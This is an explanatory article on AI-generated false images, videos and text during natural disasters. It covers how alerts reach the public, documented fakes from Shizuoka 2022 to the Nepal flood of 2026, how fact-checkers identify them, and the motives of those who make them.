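# AI-generated false content during natural disasters and emergency response

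## How do people and rescuers get their information in a disaster?

AI-generated false content is images, video, audio or text made or altered with generative AI that misrepresent what is happening, whatever the maker intended. Generative AI is software that produces new material from patterns it has learned in large datasets. In hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires, people now come across false content including pictures of damage that never happened, invented warnings and wrong answers from chatbots. This is harmful in a disaster because people have to decide within hours, sometimes minutes, whether to leave home, and rescue crews have to decide where to go first. Both rely heavily on messages from strangers.

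Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive, and disinformation is false information that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive. The same picture can be disinformation when its maker posts it to deceive people and misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it. The *World Disasters Report 2026* from the IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, uses the same two definitions, but its term "AI-generated fake content" covers only malicious or deceptive material. A wider definition that doesn't depend on intent suits disasters better, since a joke image or a chatbot's mistake can also send someone down a flooded road. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) distinguishes who or what wrote a message from whether the message is true. A person can post a false rumour, and an AI system can accurately restate an official warning.

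### From the forecaster to the front door

In the United States, for example, when a river is about to flood a town, a forecaster at the National Weather Service or a county emergency manager writes an alert and submits it to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A county has to apply to FEMA for authorisation and use software that FEMA has approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), the gateway authenticates the sender, checks that the message fits a standard digital format, and sends the alert simultaneously to radio and television stations, mobile networks, more than 1,000 weather-radio transmitters and an online feed, where every alert has its issuer's digital signature. Phones receive it as a Wireless Emergency Alert, a text of up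 to 360 characters with a distinctive sound and vibration. Participating carriers' cell towers broadcast it to every compatible phone in the target area, and nobody has to sign up.

The government built this gateway after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts over the broadcast system before the storm came ashore.

False content is hard to introduce at this first step because an impostor would need an authorised account. Officials can still send false alerts by mistake, as in 2018, when a false ballistic-missile alert in Hawaii caused panic among some of the people who received it. Authentication confirms who sent a message, but not whether the message is right. Forecasters and emergency managers also use reports from the public, so a fabricated photograph could in principle influence a genuine alert.

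This protection does not extend beyond the gateway. Agencies repeat their warnings on social media, news sites quote them, and people share screenshots, which carry no digital signature that a reader could check. In these channels, a fake alert (a message that imitates or invents an official warning, forecast or order) can circulate alongside real ones.

Genuine alerts can also become false as people pass them on. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of decades of research on how the public responds to warnings, describes people forwarding alerts to friends outside the target area, so that someone who ought to shelter indoors may receive an order to evacuate. Sutton, in *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message*, describes a case from a wildfire near Jennings, Oklahoma. The official alert had the capitalised word EMERGENCY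 directly before a distance, 3 miles. Someone on X misread this in haste and told readers of a "level 3 hazardous materials emergency", though few people saw the post.

### Milling

People almost never act on a warning as soon as they receive it. According to the National Academies, before people take a protective action, such as evacuating, sheltering or boiling water, they have to understand the message, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do, and they look for confirmation along the way. The time they spend checking a warning with others before acting on it is called milling, and it happens whatever the hazard, technology or source. Families then delay further while they wait for children to come home, collect pets and pack.

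*Testing the public’s response to receiving severe flood warnings* showed focus groups simulated phone alerts and asked what they would do. Four answers made up 92% of the total: prepare to evacuate, find out whether the message was true and how great the risk was, contact people, and click the link. Among participants who had lived through a flood, 87% said they would prepare to evacuate, compared with 35% of all participants, although the groups were small.

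Some of this checking now happens in public. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* analyzes online comments about Typhoon Ragasa in China, in which people asked when the storm would land, how strong the wind would be and whether work would stop. Other users gave advice, such as to leave low-lying areas. In three coastal counties of Mississippi, however, residents told researchers that they trusted family and friends most, followed by television, radio and phone alerts.

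People spend less time checking a warning when it is more complete. The research that the National Academies reviewed suggests a message should say what to do, by when, where, what the hazard can do, and who is sending it. When researchers showed people mock alerts of 90 characters (the limit for American phone alerts at the time) and 140 characters, the most common first reaction was confusion and fear, along with a wish to find out more. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation. The study measured what people intended to do after reading a test message, which is weaker evidence than what people do in a real flood, but its result agrees with the older fieldwork.

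People search for whatever a warning leaves out, and this gives false content its best chance to reach them. They check feeds where anyone can post, and they ask relatives who may have been misinformed themselves. The National Academies note that an official alert gains credibility when a familiar account shares it, and so does a misleading message. People now ask chatbots too, which may give false reassurance, meaning an answer that would lead a reader to conclude there is no danger while an official alert is active. People who know that fakes are common may also dismiss a real picture of a flood, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

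People move sooner when they can see the hazard or see their neighbours leaving. A fabricated video could fake either cue, or show a calm street when the real one is not calm. People who are misled could lose time they need to respond. In research on tornado warnings, the best lead time is between 15 and just over 30 minutes, so ten minutes spent on false information would use up roughly a third to two thirds of it.

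False information can also mislead people after they decide to act on a warning, when they need the address of a shelter or a road that is still passable. A wrong answer then can cancel the benefit of the warning.

### How rescuers find out where to go

Responders learn what is damaged and where help is needed from emergency calls, crews on the ground, road and wildfire cameras and, increasingly, public social media posts. Using posts this way is called social sensing.

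The January 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed more than 230,000 people, and the response was an early large trial of crowdsourcing. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), relief agencies had a system for sharing information among their own teams but no good way to collect it from Haitians. Volunteers abroad collected it with Ushahidi, an open-source mapping program that Kenyans had first developed and used. They plotted text messages and social media posts about trapped people, medical emergencies and shortages of food or water on a public online map. People in Haiti could text their needs to a free number, 4636, and Creole speakers around the world translated and mapped the messages, with a median delay of under five minutes. The hardest part was verifying reports and picking out the urgent ones, which people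 did by hand.

People in Houston, a rich city, turned to the same practice during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when the emergency line failed under the load. The city's 911 system usually handles about 8,000 calls a day, but between August 26 and 27 it received more than 56,000 in 15 hours. People who could not get through posted their addresses on Twitter with tags such as #sosHarvey, and volunteers compiled lists from the posts.

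In *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what those volunteers had been looking at. From 47 million tweets containing words connected with the storm or its rescuers, they kept original English posts with a local postcode, labelled these by hand and found 824 separate rescue requests that they could map. About half of the requests they found either lacked information a rescuer would need or left out the tags and accounts that rescuers were following. Yet 41% of the mapped requests came from areas that FEMA rated as having minimal flood risk, so the posts provided information that official maps did not. The sample leaves out anyone who wrote in Spanish or gave no postcode, so the true number of requests was certainly higher.

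Software has since taken over part of the volunteers' work. Zhou and Zhan describe programs that pick rescue requests out of the stream of posts and others that locate and group reports of damage. The newest use large language models, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots, to write summaries for emergency services. None of these arrangements checks senders as FEMA does, so AI-written pleas for help could get mixed in with real ones. Concern about false information predates the technology. In 2018 the National Academies found that many emergency managers hesitated to use social media, partly for fear of misinformation. The managers also had trouble telling local residents from a worldwide audience.

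### Disaster rumours before generative AI

By the third day after New Orleans's levees broke in 2005, rumours of looting and lawlessness were so widespread that many recovery efforts stopped or started late, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*. The article gives no figures for how many efforts were affected or for how long. When Superstorm Sandy reached the east coast of the United States in 2012, people shared altered photographs of sharks swimming in the streets. There were also false reports that the New York Stock Exchange was under water and that the electricity company had cut off Manhattan's power. *The Impact of Misinformation on Social Media in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Hilberts, Govers and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 1.8 million tweets about Sandy, of which 10,350 carried fake images and 5,767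 carried real ones. Tweets with fake images outnumbered those with real ones by nearly two to one, but made up only about 0.6% of the total.

False claims spread through text as well as pictures. During Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, a false claim spread that officials were checking immigration status at shelters. Hilberts and colleagues write that it discouraged undocumented immigrants from seeking safety, but the study they cite only counted tweets, so it cannot show how many people stayed away. Most of the Harvey tweets it counted (1,440 of 2,032) corrected the claim after it had spread, as did 259 of the 601 Irma tweets.

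The following year, during floods in Kerala, India, false WhatsApp messages warned that a dam was about to burst. Households fled by road and emergency operations halted, according to a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience (AIDR). The commentary also reports that people thought some of the nearly 500 deaths were linked to false messages, but it doesn't confirm the link.

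### What generative AI changed

None of those rumours needed AI, and the easiest method, captioning real footage of one storm as another, still doesn't. But AI has made it easier to create something new. Whoever faked the picture of a shark in a street during Hurricane Sandy had to find a suitable photograph and know how to alter it. Now someone with no editing skill can quickly produce a picture of a particular flooded street by typing a sentence, and a second version from a different angle by typing another. In 2005 the IFRC was mainly concerned with what people in disasters did not know. In its 2026 report, which is about falsehood, it says AI has sped up production and lowered the barriers for people who want to manipulate others. This is a general judgement, and the report gives no figures on cost.

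AI has changed text at least as much as images. Zhou and Zhan cite research showing that language models can write false messages that are persuasive, specific to a place and hard to distinguish from human writing. A model can supply local details that used to suggest a message came from a witness, such as a street name or the bridge everyone uses, even if its user has never seen the town.

New Yorkers speak 208 languages, and in 2016 the city could send emergency alerts in only 18 of them. With a chatbot, people can now write a false warning in many of the others, or translate a true one, without speaking the language.

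## What AI-generated fakes have circulated in disasters?

### The first cases

The earliest known case followed a typhoon that brought record rain to Shizuoka Prefecture, Japan, in September 2022. A 45-year-old man died there amid cave-ins and landslides. Two days later, according to *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?*, three pictures made with text-to-image software appeared on Twitter, showing homes and streets under mud and debris. The caption called them drone photographs.

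According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *靜岡假水災照片的警示 AI製圖潛藏的謠言威脅*, the person who posted the pictures of flooded villages in Shizuoka admitted using AI in a reply under the same post 12 hours later. The user wrote that they hadn't expected the pictures to spread so easily and apologised to the real flood victims, but the pictures kept circulating. Prefecture officials said that some districts had flooded, though far less severely than the pictures showed, and that the water had already gone down. Fact-checkers in Japan had noticed strange reflections and streets without a single car or utility pole. They typed "flood disaster, Shizuoka" into Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and got very similar scenes, though that doesn't prove which tool the poster used.

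Shizuoka was probably the first case, since nobody seems to have documented an older one and Stable Diffusion had been public for only about a month.

In August 2023, a Facebook and Instagram account posted dramatic AI-generated storm pictures with the caption "Idalia is here", referring to Hurricane Idalia. PetaPixel's *TV Station Calls Out Fake AI Images of Hurricane Idalia* (2023) quotes a Fox Weather meteorologist who said the pictures had 23 million views and 181,000 shares. A television segment is a weak source for these figures, but hundreds of commenters praised the photographer, so people clearly thought the pictures were real photographs.

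### Hurricane Helene, 2024

Hurricane Helene, in September 2024, was the deadliest storm to hit the US mainland since Katrina. In the days afterwards, people shared an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a life jacket, clutching a puppy in a boat on floodwater. Some thought it should win a Pulitzer Prize. The earliest copy that reporters found for KGW's *Viral images of a crying girl clutching a puppy during Hurricane Helene* was an October 1 X post from a user who often shares conservative content, but they couldn't confirm whether that user had made it. The picture then spread across right-wing platforms, often alongside criticism of the federal government's response to the storm.

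Some of the posts drew millions of views, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024). X users then added a community note, a user-written correction, flagging the picture as probably AI-generated. Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his post, but Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia, kept hers. She wrote that she didn't know where the photo came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter", because it stood for what people were living through.

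The maker of the picture of a child holding a puppy and the tool used remain unknown, so the evidence that it is AI-generated comes from the picture itself. Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) points to a left hand with four fingers and an unnatural gloss on the skin and life jacket. For Lead Stories, Travis (2024), in *Fact Check*, ran the picture through TrueMedia, software that estimates whether AI made a piece of content, which returned "substantial evidence" that it had. *Incident 817* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still calls the Helene images "purportedly" AI-generated.

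KGW's reporters compared three versions of a scene showing a girl and a dog in a boat. The girl looks like the same person in each, but the dog, life jacket and boat are different, so the three versions can't all come from one real rescue.

Other Helene fakes included pictures of animals stranded on rooftops and one of Donald Trump, then the Republican presidential candidate, wading through water above his knees. Trump did visit Valdosta, Georgia, on September 30, and the press covered the trip widely, but O'Rourke (2024), in *Trump surveyed Hurricane Helene damage in Georgia, but not from deep floodwaters*, concluded that the wading picture was fabricated. Attaching a fake scene to a real visit makes the scene more believable, and fakes in later disasters used the same trick.

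### The Los Angeles wildfires, January 2025

The fires that broke out around Los Angeles on January 7, 2025, destroyed more than 18,000 buildings and forced more than 200,000 people to evacuate. The best-known fake of the fires shows the Hollywood sign in flames. *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?* (Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the sign has an extra L that many viewers overlooked.

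This study is more useful than any single case because the researchers collected the fakes systematically. They took the 148 members of the International Fact-Checking Network, kept the 36 that publish in English, and searched their articles for wildfire visuals identified as AI-generated. Ten organisations had flagged 83 in total, 44 images and 39 videos. The researchers traced each one to a post on X, then coded the post and the first hundred relevant comments under it.

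Only 32 of the 83 were plain realistic scenes. Another 23 mixed real scenery with something artificial, such as flames. Twenty were exaggerated or fantastical, and eight showed public figures or officials making statements they never made.

The coders also judged each post's purpose from its caption. They classified 35 posts as illustrations of the disaster, which they defined as artistic work that openly states its AI origin, and 30 as attempts to mislead, for example by showing fire in places that weren't burning. The other 18 celebrated resilience or shared news. Judging intent from a caption is partly guesswork, and a picture labeled as AI art can still fool people who later see it without the caption.

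Of the 8,300 comments in the sample, 81% treated the visual as misinformation. That share may not hold for viewers in general, because the sample consists of posts that fact-checkers had already exposed, and people who comment differ from people who scroll past. The 81% figure is also hard to reconcile with a separate count in the study, in which 35% of the comments were positive, a label for optimism or trust, and 26% were unsure.

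The engagement figures also need care, because the paper's total of about 8.2 million likes matches its averages per post only if there were 92 posts, not 83. The sample also leaves out anything that fact-checkers missed, that was in another language or that stayed on another platform, such as a neighbourhood chat group.

### From the Pacific to Afghanistan, summer 2025

After an 8.8-magnitude earthquake near Russia in the summer of 2025, a Facebook account in Papua New Guinea posted a compilation that seemed to show a tsunami striking Japan. It drew more than 11 million views. Every clip was AI-generated, and Elmas (2025), in *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*, traced them to a user known for fake weather reels, which is stronger evidence than a visual oddity because it identifies the source. Exaggerated pictures also spread on Facebook during floods in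 Taiwan that July. *FACT CHECK* (2025), by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, attributed them to accounts seeking engagement.

The fakes from Afghanistan spread further because newspapers published them. On August 31 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake killed more than 800 people, mostly in the mountains of Kunar province. MailOnline, the Daily Express, the Mirror and The Sun illustrated their reports with two pictures of shattered buildings under a moonlit sky, and The Times used one of them. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) found that both were very likely AI-generated.

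The evidence here was of a new kind, an invisible watermark called SynthID that Google's image tools embed in what they produce. It remains detectable after an image is resized or loses quality. When Full Fact's staff looked up the two pictures in Google Lens, it labelled each "made with Google AI". Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed the watermark and thought the pictures were most likely entirely AI-generated.

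Full Fact said only that the picture was "very likely" AI-generated, because SynthID shows that a Google tool processed the file, and somebody could have used one to touch up a real photograph of the ruins. Google had similarly said it couldn't confirm how, or how much, AI had changed an earlier picture that supposedly showed the Los Angeles fires.

Nobody has found the original source of the pictures. The Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News posted them on X within hours of the earthquake, and MailOnline said it had taken them from an established Afghan news website. A fake can gain credibility this way, because British picture editors may trust a local outlet and their readers may trust a national newspaper. All five papers took the pictures down once Full Fact contacted them, but The Times and The Sun added no note for readers, and the Express left one picture at the top of its live feed for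 a while.

### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with sustained winds of 295 km/h. It was the first big natural disaster since OpenAI released a new version of Sora, its text-to-video model, the month before. Forecasters had predicted the storm days in advance, which gave people plenty of time to make fakes.

By Monday, October 27, with the hurricane still offshore, journalists at the news agency AFP had found dozens of AI-generated videos about it, most of them with Sora's watermark. Their report, which The Standard in Hong Kong carried, describes invented newscasts, severe flooding, sharks in the water and scenes of human suffering. Other clips played down the storm by showing supposed Jamaicans partying, boating, jet-skiing and swimming as it approached, often with strong accents that seemed meant to reinforce a stereotype. In one, an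 old man yells at the hurricane that he won't "move for a little breeze".

Some viewers believed the videos were real, whether or not they had a watermark. "God please protect grandpa's home and mango tree," one person wrote under the video of the old man, and another asked him to post updates on his property. People offered similar prayers under a clip of a woman holding babies and crying for help in a roofless house. The comments don't show how many people were fooled, or whether any of them were in Jamaica and deciding whether to leave home.

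The clips spread mainly on TikTok, where only some had the label the platform requires on realistic AI content. After AFP reported them, TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen, along with several accounts devoted to posting them. AFP also found a few on Facebook and Instagram. Dana Morris Dixon, Jamaica's information minister, said she had seen the videos in many of her WhatsApp groups, and urged people to rely on official channels.

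Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* reports what a group of European broadcasters found when they checked content circulating after the storm made landfall. AI clips were only part of the misleading content. For part of the day of landfall, TikTok's top result for the hurricane was a video with more than 1.3 million views that used no AI. An account with the profile picture "Tornado News USA" had stitched together a dozen clips, most of which had already circulated as footage of earlier storms, and one of which showed a US flag. Real footage from Jamaica was scarce, partly because power cuts made it hard for residents to post, and old and invented material filled the gap.

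The broadcasters used Google's SynthID detector to confirm that one clip, which had nearly half a million views and no AI label, was AI-generated. Another clip showed a man shouting in Jamaican dialect as floodwater swept him away. Many commenters asked whether anyone had helped him, although the clip had a Sora logo and an "AI" hashtag.

Two of the most-watched AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa showed four sharks in a flooded hotel pool and Kingston's airport in ruins. These and other fakes got millions of views, according to *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025). The two reporters tried to find out who had made the shark video. One copy on Instagram had the watermark of Yulian_Studios, a TikTok account whose owner claims to make AI visual effects in the Dominican Republic. The shark video wasn't on the account's page, but the page did have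 another AI clip, of a man clinging to a palm tree in hurricane winds. This evidence suggests that the account made the shark video but doesn't prove it.

The evidence of AI generation is stronger for Melissa than for any other case since Shizuoka. Most of the clips AFP found carry the generator's logo, so identifying them doesn't depend on studying hands or reflections. The shark video is less certain, since the evidence is a misshapen shark, a community note on X and that one account. Logos aren't foolproof, though. The broadcasters thought Sora's was harder to remove because it moves around the frame, but Chan and Sobhan write that third-party tools remove such logos quite easily and leave a blur behind.

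A week or so later, Typhoon Tino, known internationally as Kalmaegi, flooded Cebu in the Philippines. A picture of submerged settlements below a half-cleared mountain went viral with a caption saying that Cebu was drowning, which was roughly true. VERA Files (2025) judged the picture probably AI-generated based on detection tools, which are weaker evidence than a watermark.

### Nepal and the other disasters of 2026

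On August 26, 2026, a glacier collapse sent a torrent of water and debris down the valleys along the border between Nepal and Tibet. By the end of the month, at least 616 people were dead and close to 2,000 were missing. False footage appeared online within hours of the collapse.

The fake that spread furthest was a video of an explosion at the foot of a dam, which then gives way. People shared it as proof that a missile or an F-16 had caused the flood. One Facebook post from the Philippines had 1.8 million views and 2,000 shares when VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) examined it. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that checks suspect media, ran the video through five detectors, and all of them indicated that AI was used.

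Even without the detectors, the clip's date shows that it can't have been made to depict this flood. In *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, Atkinson found it online on May 10, more than three months before the flood. Early copies had an AI watermark, according to SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026). People now reuse AI clips from one disaster to the next, as they do old storm footage.

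Another fake, a pair of pictures that seemed to show a riverside town before and after the flood, circulated on Facebook and Instagram. One post named the town as Trishuli Bazaar, which the flood had hit, but neither picture matches the terrain there. For Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), a researcher ran the pictures through OpenAI's checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark in the combined image and in each half. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now adds SynthID, which Google invented, to its own images, along with signed information about the file's origin. In 2024 fact-checkers had to count a girl's fingers to identify a fake, but by 2026 they could sometimes name the company whose tool made a picture, if that tool marks its images.

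A third clip, of a wave hitting a village street, also contained a SynthID watermark. Atkinson noticed a man briefly splitting into two people and the buildings turning into boulders.

Fact-checkers disagreed about whether a video of an elephant pulling a man out of floodwater was real. People shared it as a scene from Nepal, but everyone who checked it found that it had been online since August 9 with captions about floods in Assam, India. Atkinson treated it as footage of the Assam flood, which an Indian news outlet had posted. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) cites a fact-checking team that found physically impossible movement in the clip, and a detector that classed it as AI-generated. The question remains open, but the clip is more likely AI-generated than real. The news outlet's post is weak evidence that it is real, given what five British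 papers did with the Afghan pictures.

Most of the fabrications about the Nepal floods were not made with AI, according to Borkotoky's summary of work by a network of fact-checkers. One video of women lying as if dead was a staged performance that an Instagram creator had uploaded on July 3 with a laughing emoji. People first passed it off as showing victims of the Assam floods later that month. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that people then presented it as showing victims in Nepal. Someone else presented footage of a 2023 mud rescue in the Congo as a rescue in Nepal. Paula Dootson of the Queensland University of Technology told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common kind of problematic visual that response agencies face. Kimura's *Disaster misinformation raises stakes for Japan's social media users* describes similar problems after the Kumamoto earthquake of July 28, including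 old footage, exaggerated videos and baseless predictions of more quakes.

The evidence from Georgia in November 2026 is much thinner. Floods in Fannin County, in the north of the state, led to 97 water rescues and no deaths, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Fannin County floods* (2026). On November 10 a small local site, The Atlanta Focal, published *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026), in which emergency managers blame AI-generated misinformation for complicating the recovery. County officials also disputed false online claims about what caused the flood, according to the summary of Lupiani's *North Georgia flooding* (2026), published the same day, but the summary doesn't mention AI. Without a particular picture or clip to examine, the claim that AI was involved rests only on officials' impressions.

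### The recurring kinds

The same few kinds of scene recur across disasters, and exaggerated damage is the most common. In the Los Angeles sample, 40 of the 83 visuals showed landmarks on fire, scenes of destruction or a bigger fire than the real one. The Shizuoka, Taiwan and Cebu pictures also exaggerate damage, as does the fake of a ruined airport in Kingston. Such fakes are hard to refute from far away because they often exaggerate a real event, such as a flood. They do the most practical harm when they show damage to something people need to use, such as the bridges in faked pictures from Lancaster, England, and Queensland, Australia.

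Other fakes show invented victims, such as a girl with a puppy or a mother in a roofless house. They rarely misrepresent the hazard itself, but they draw sympathy for people who don't exist, which leads to prayers, shares and political anger.

Some fakes show rescues that never happened, including 11 of the 83 Los Angeles visuals. Under one video of firefighters saving animals, viewers argued over whether it was acceptable to use AI for this, and some defended it as a way to raise awareness. The picture of Trump in the floodwater also falsely shows him as a rescuer. People who believe these fakes get a wrong idea of who is helping and how well the response is going.

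Some fakes misrepresent what happened or why. The clearest example is the claim that a dam in Nepal was bombed, and the oldest is sharks in flooded streets. Several news outlets fell for a fake shark on a flooded motorway during Hurricane Irene, a year before people shared shark fakes during Sandy. Dozens of AI-generated sharks circulated online around the time of Hurricane Melissa. Other posts predict imaginary storms or earthquakes for one American state after another.

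Fakes that play down the danger are the rarest kind, and Hurricane Melissa is the only disaster for which fact-checkers seem to have recorded more than a few. Nearly all other fakes exaggerate the danger. Someone who believes a fake of a ruined airport, for example, may worry too much or leave too early. The fakes of the jet-skiers and the old man with his "little breeze" made a Category 5 hurricane look safe to sit out. They circulated the day before it arrived, when people in Jamaica still had time to get to a shelter.

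## How much of the false content is made with AI, and who makes it?

### The share

AI probably accounts for a minority of the false content in most disasters, but nobody seems to have published a count that separates AI-generated fakes from recycled, miscaptioned or staged ones for any named disaster. The nearest thing is a guide that Borkotoky published five days after the Nepal flood of August 2026, using the work of Fact Crescendo, a fact-checking network with desks in India and several nearby countries. The guide sorts the fabrications, most of them not machine-made, into five kinds:

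- AI-generated clips, such as the elephant pulling a man out of floodwater.
- Staged videos, such as the one of women lying as if dead.
- Fiction that people mistake for footage. A clip of a woman and a small boy in floodwater, which people shared as Nepal, came from the Indonesian television series *Lautan Cinta*. The child actor's family had uploaded it in July, thanking the crew for hours spent in cold water.
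- Real footage from another place or year, which is by far the largest kind. One clip of the "first moments" of the disaster joined a 2024 mine-waste dam failure in Myanmar to a house falling into the Yellowstone River in Montana in 2022.
- Compilations that are mostly true. A viewer who checks one clip, finds it genuine and stops there will also trust the borrowed clip next to it.

The guide has no totals, and its publisher notes that AI tools may have helped to draft it. Of the seven clips that Borkotoky names as false footage of Nepal, only the elephant video is AI-generated. Those clips were chosen to illustrate the guide, so they don't show how much of the false footage was made with AI. Other fact-checkers found at least four more AI fakes of the same flood (the exploding dam, the before-and-after pictures, the wave in the village street and a flooded park), so the proportion depends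 heavily on whose list one reads. A day after the flood, Nicholas (2026) reported in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* that AI images and foreign footage were appearing side by side on Facebook.

Fact-checkers look at posts that have gone viral or that readers send in, and they tend to publish what they can settle. Recycled footage is easy to settle because an older copy exists, and Borkotoky writes that a reverse image search resolved most of the network's checks. A newly generated clip has no older copy to find. Published fact-checks therefore probably make recycled footage look more common than it is, though editors who find AI fakes more newsworthy would skew the numbers the other way. The 83 visuals from the Los Angeles fires can't be used to estimate AI's share, because the researchers collected only AI-generated ones.

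Two fact-checkers can also classify the same clip differently. Full Fact's *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week's flood* gives a date for the elephant video but no origin, whereas The Quint, an Indian news site, called it AI-generated after a detector gave it a score of 95.9%. A tally would count the clip as misdated if it used Full Fact's check and as AI-generated if it used The Quint's.

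AI detectors are an unreliable way to count AI-made fakes. Three tools gave the video of the flooded park AI scores of 90% to 99%, but four of the eight detectors in a fourth tool did not flag it, The Quint reported. VERA Files ran two screenshots of a fake from the November 2025 typhoons in the Philippines through one detector, which flagged only one.

Some fakes belong in more than one category. The exploding dam clip is both AI-generated and recycled. One X post that blamed the flood on an F-16 joined the dam clip to 26 seconds of real security-camera footage from the border (Lead Stories, 2026). After floods in Texas in July 2025, AAP fact-checkers examined each clip in a compilation for *Internet awash with fake AI footage of Texas floods*. They traced one clip, which had been flipped, to Beijing, and did not establish whether another showed Texas.

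There is no good basis for estimating what percentage of false disaster content is made with AI. Outsiders can't count what circulates in private chat groups, and Jamaica's information minister saw the Hurricane Melissa fakes in such groups. Nobody counts false text either, and a false message about a power cut looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so AI's share of written rumours is unknown. Wu and colleagues make the general point that fact-checks document individual episodes and can't measure how often such things happen. Counting clips also wouldn't show how many people saw each one. Borkotoky's ranking, which puts recycled real footage well ahead, is still believable because specialists on other disasters describe the same pattern.

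### Accounts that earn money from views

Money is the best-documented motive, partly because police and courts have looked into it. In May 2023, a media company owned by two people surnamed Zhang and Chen used AI to make a fake video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing, in eastern China. Police concluded that they had made it to earn money from viral traffic, and found that the company had made several other AI videos for the same purpose. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, Zhang and Chen each got 13 months in prison.

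TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays accounts mainly according to how popular their videos are, and as of August 2026 an account needed 100,000 views in the previous 30 days to qualify, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of what Reddit users call AI "slop". When TikTok launched the programme in 2024, it paid only for original videos longer than a minute, so a ten-second clip earned nothing by itself but could help an account reach the threshold.

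Cheap AI generation improves the odds of reaching that threshold. Most videos get few views, and nobody can predict which will take off. Someone with a generator can keep posting through a hundred failures, which isn't feasible for someone who films or edits every video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to opening a combination lock by trying every number. Disasters improve the odds further, because people search for footage when little real footage is available.

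In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues also examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and accounts that specialise in automated production had posted more than 80% of those. Far fewer Instagram results contained AI imagery, and such accounts had posted just over 15% of them. The hashtags were general ones such as #health and #trump, and the data cover only a few days, so the figures describe automated production in general rather than its role in disasters. The genres they identified did include realistic footage of natural disasters that looked as if an amateur had shot it.

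Platform payments are only one source of income for people who post false content. Fact Crescendo's *False* describes several people who posted a fake video of a collapsing bridge after a recent earthquake and put links to low-credibility websites in the comments. Popular accounts are also worth money. In May 2026 a user surnamed Zhu published an AI-written article about tourists stuck for an hour in a cliff lift at Zhangjiajie, a scenic area in Hunan. The lift had never broken down. Police said Zhu wanted more followers to make the account commercially more valuable, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026).

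Chinese police attribute nearly every case to a wish for traffic, and their statements rarely mention payment. In November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten typical cases of AI-generated rumours from that year. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes six of them. Police said five of the six people wanted attention or traffic and the sixth was expressing personal dissatisfaction. That wording doesn't distinguish people who earned money from people who just liked being noticed. None of the six cases was about a natural disaster, and only one, a fake collapse of Zhangjiajie's glass bridge, was about a physical emergency.

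### Hobbyists, pranksters and political accounts

Some of the people who make these videos are open about using AI. When floods hit Patna, in India, an Instagram user presented a video of a train stranded in the water as real. DW, the German broadcaster, traced it to an account whose owner describes themselves as an "AI Video creator" and had asked viewers not to take the clip as real footage. In August 2025, Filipinos shared a video that appeared to show Manila's elevated highway collapsing in an earthquake. VERA Files traced one of its clips to a TikTok page devoted to AI content.

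A disclaimer in a caption or profile is lost when somebody downloads the video and reposts it. The exploding dam video may have a similar history, since Lead Stories found that early copies appeared alongside a series of clips of jets bombing dams. Some of these makers may also be earning money from views, and a "simulation" account's profile doesn't show whether its owner is a hobbyist.

Pranksters are harder to document. The closest AI case is from Qinghai, in western China, where a man generated a photo of himself in the Yellow River to make his wife believe he was attempting suicide. Police launched a full search and later detained him, according to OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026), a summary that software wrote from news reports. He was trying to deceive one person, not the public. People were already playing pranks during natural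 disasters before generative AI. After the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, a 20-year-old man in Japan tweeted a real picture of a lion in a street, from another country, and wrote that it had escaped from a zoo. The zoo got more than a hundred calls.

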